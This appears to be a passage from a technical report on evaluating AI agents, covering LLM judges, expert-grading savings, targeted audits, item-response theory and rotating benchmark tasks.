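Other results are mixed. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a test of judges on 3,808 tool-using workflows, judges of all sizes levelled off at 77–82% accuracy on hard requests when they had no reference answer. Supplying the answer sometimes lowered their accuracy, while structured rubrics raised it by up to 6.5 points. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged agents' work from inside the Codex harness and agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions. Each decision covered a single rubric criterion, and all the work came from one model, so the result doesn't show that the judge could assess a whole memo as reliably. Tools can help a judge recalculate the memo's figures or find the customer's contract, but they are less help in deciding whether the recommendation is wise.

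### Measured savings on agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how much automated judges reduce the expert grading needed, using two datasets from evaluations of real agents. One, AgentRewardBench, has expert verdicts on 1,106 runs by web agents. The other has 35 coding agents' repairs for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and uses test results in place of expert grades.

| Dataset | Quantity estimated | Worth of one trusted grade |
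|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | One agent's success rate | 1.64 |
| AgentRewardBench | Difference between two agents | 1.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 80 graded tasks | Difference between two versions of an agent | About 1.1 |

The first two figures are averages of the theoretical maximum for each judge. The last follows from Li's finding that the judge narrowed the interval by 5%, since 1/0.95² is about 1.1.

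Judges save less in comparisons because two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, which leaves few differences for the judge to detect. If the judge has the same error rates for both versions, the extra value of a grade changes by this factor:

**(1 − r) / (1 − rₑ)**

Here *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results on a task, and *r*ₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If *r* is 0.6 and *r*ₑ is 0.2, the factor is one half, so a grade worth 1.64 when estimating one success rate would be worth 1.32 when comparing the two versions.

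Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every later agent would save more expert judgement, but it works badly because the errors depend on the agent. On the same coding tasks, the judges accepted failed repairs from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Correcting a new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

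The error grows so much because the correction divides by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad work. For one judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the median rates were about 90% and 66%, a difference of 0.24, so a five-point error becomes one of about 21 points.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) found the same problem in a partly simulated comparison of four agents. Reused error rates biased one agent's score by 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Random human audits of the agents' own results kept the bias below 0.3 points. Evaluators therefore need new expert grades for each agent, which can be hard to get even with enough money. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, notes that adding newer models becomes harder as the organisation loses access to the original experts, and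 that a new panel would give different numbers.

Without those grades, a judge can make evaluators overconfident. Li compared three judges' conclusions about 20 pairs of agent versions with test results. In eight of the 60 cases, the judge's grades indicated a clear improvement, but the tests were inconclusive.

### Choosing which results experts see

If a judge makes most of its mistakes on a few difficult results, experts should review more of those. Evaluators avoid bias by giving every result some chance of selection and dividing each correction by that chance. The estimate is most precise when a result's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected error rate on that result.

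Suppose a judge grades 1,000 results. It is confident about 800 of them and wrong on 2% of those, and it is unsure about the other 200 and wrong on 35% of those. If experts can grade only 100 results, evaluators should select about 50 from each group, which is about 6% of the confident cases and 26% of the unsure ones. The estimate is then as precise as one from 160 expert grades spread evenly across all the results. If experts graded only the unsure cases, evaluators would not find out if the judge was wrong more often than expected on the confident ones.

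The measured gains from targeting are smaller. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat an older Claude model in chatbot comparisons. Their targeted method needed about 40% of the usual budget, but grading a random share did nearly as well. The "expert" in that test was also a model, which probably made it easier for the judge to imitate. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, estimates from uniform audits had only 7.7% more variance than those from ideally targeted ones. *TRACE* (2026) used targeting instead to train a classifier that explains agents' failures, and 300 targeted labels were as useful as 400 random ones.

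Disagreement between human graders can also show where more senior judgement is needed. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for computer-use agents, three annotators labelled each run, and two senior reviewers examined the runs on which the annotators disagreed. The work took about 800 hours in total. Reviewing only the disagreements saves the senior reviewers' time, but it misses any run on which all three annotators made the same mistake.

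The choice of which runs experts read should depend on stakes as well as uncertainty. If one run in 10,000 includes a dangerous action, a random sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of containing it. A safety team would do better to have the judge flag suspicious runs, then read all of those. The team would still need to read a random sample of the unflagged runs to learn what the judge misses.

Evaluators may also want to stop paying experts as soon as the result looks clear. This means checking the results repeatedly, which ordinary confidence intervals aren't designed for. When Ameur and colleagues checked a nominal 95% interval after each of 3,000 simulated results, it contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of trials. An interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of trials, but it was wider.

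### Fewer tasks on a common scale

Another way to save expert time is to grade fewer results. Item-response theory, which testing organisations developed for exams, estimates the agent's ability and each task's difficulty together. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) uses a common version:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

Here θ is the agent's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the task separates stronger agents from weaker ones. A task adds *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) to the information about ability, which is greatest when *P*, the agent's chance of success, is 50%. If *a* is the same for all tasks, one task that the agent would solve half the time is about as informative as five that it would solve 95% of the time, or 25 that it would solve 99% of the time.

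Evaluators first estimate each task's difficulty from earlier agents' results. They then give a new agent one task at a time, and after each one they update their estimate of its ability and choose the most informative remaining task. At the end, a second formula converts the ability estimate into a predicted score on the whole benchmark. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) puts the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so using a tenth of the tasks would save more than $300. On open-ended tasks, skipping a task also saves the expert's grading time, which usually costs much more than running the agent.

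*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) found that choosing only the most informative tasks tends to yield very hard tasks that resemble each other, which makes the predicted score less accurate. It therefore divides the tasks into bands of difficulty and picks the best from each. Agent benchmarks are also harder to shorten than question sets. They have fewer tasks, and as *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out, results depend on the harness as well as the model, so difficulties estimated with one harness may not hold with another.

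The same formula can compare agents that attempted different sets of tasks if another agent attempted both sets. Suppose agent A solves 80% of an old set, agent B solves 50% of a new set, and a third agent solves 73% of the old set and 27% of the new one. If the tasks within each set are equally difficult and *a* is one, the new set is two units harder than the old one. B would then solve about 88% of the old set, which makes it stronger than A despite its lower score.

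The Epoch Capabilities Index links many benchmarks in this way. Its disadvantage, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that its units have no natural meaning, whereas METR's horizons are in hours. A single ability number also hides differences between kinds of work, as when an agent is good at contracts but bad at spreadsheets.

### Replacing tasks on a schedule

Linking also lets evaluators replace a benchmark's tasks gradually, instead of abandoning the whole benchmark once it becomes too easy for agents or they have seen the answers. A team with 120 tasks could replace 30 every three months, so that no task stays in use for more than a year. The 90 tasks kept each time would link each edition to the previous one. At the 17 hours per task and $150 an hour assumed earlier, the new tasks would cost $76,500 a quarter, or $306,000 a year.

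The team should first retire the tasks that nearly every agent solves, since they reveal little. It then has to find out how difficult the replacements are. Running five reference agents three times on each of 30 new tasks takes 450 runs, which cost $4,500 at $10 each. Grading them costs another $67,500 if an expert spends an hour on each at $150 an hour. A cheaper first step is to predict the difficulty of coding tasks that no agent has attempted, using the method in *Agent psychometrics*. The paper suggests doing this for task sets that keep changing, such as SWE-bench Live.

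Contamination can distort the link between editions. If the reference agents have seen answers to the retained tasks, they will do better on those than on the new ones, and the new tasks will look harder than they are. The ability of an agent that scores 50% on the new tasks without having seen the answers would then be overestimated. Keeping the retained tasks private reduces the risk. The team could also rerun an open-weight model whose training ended before any of the tasks existed, but a model that old may fail so many of them that its results are little help in comparing their difficulty.
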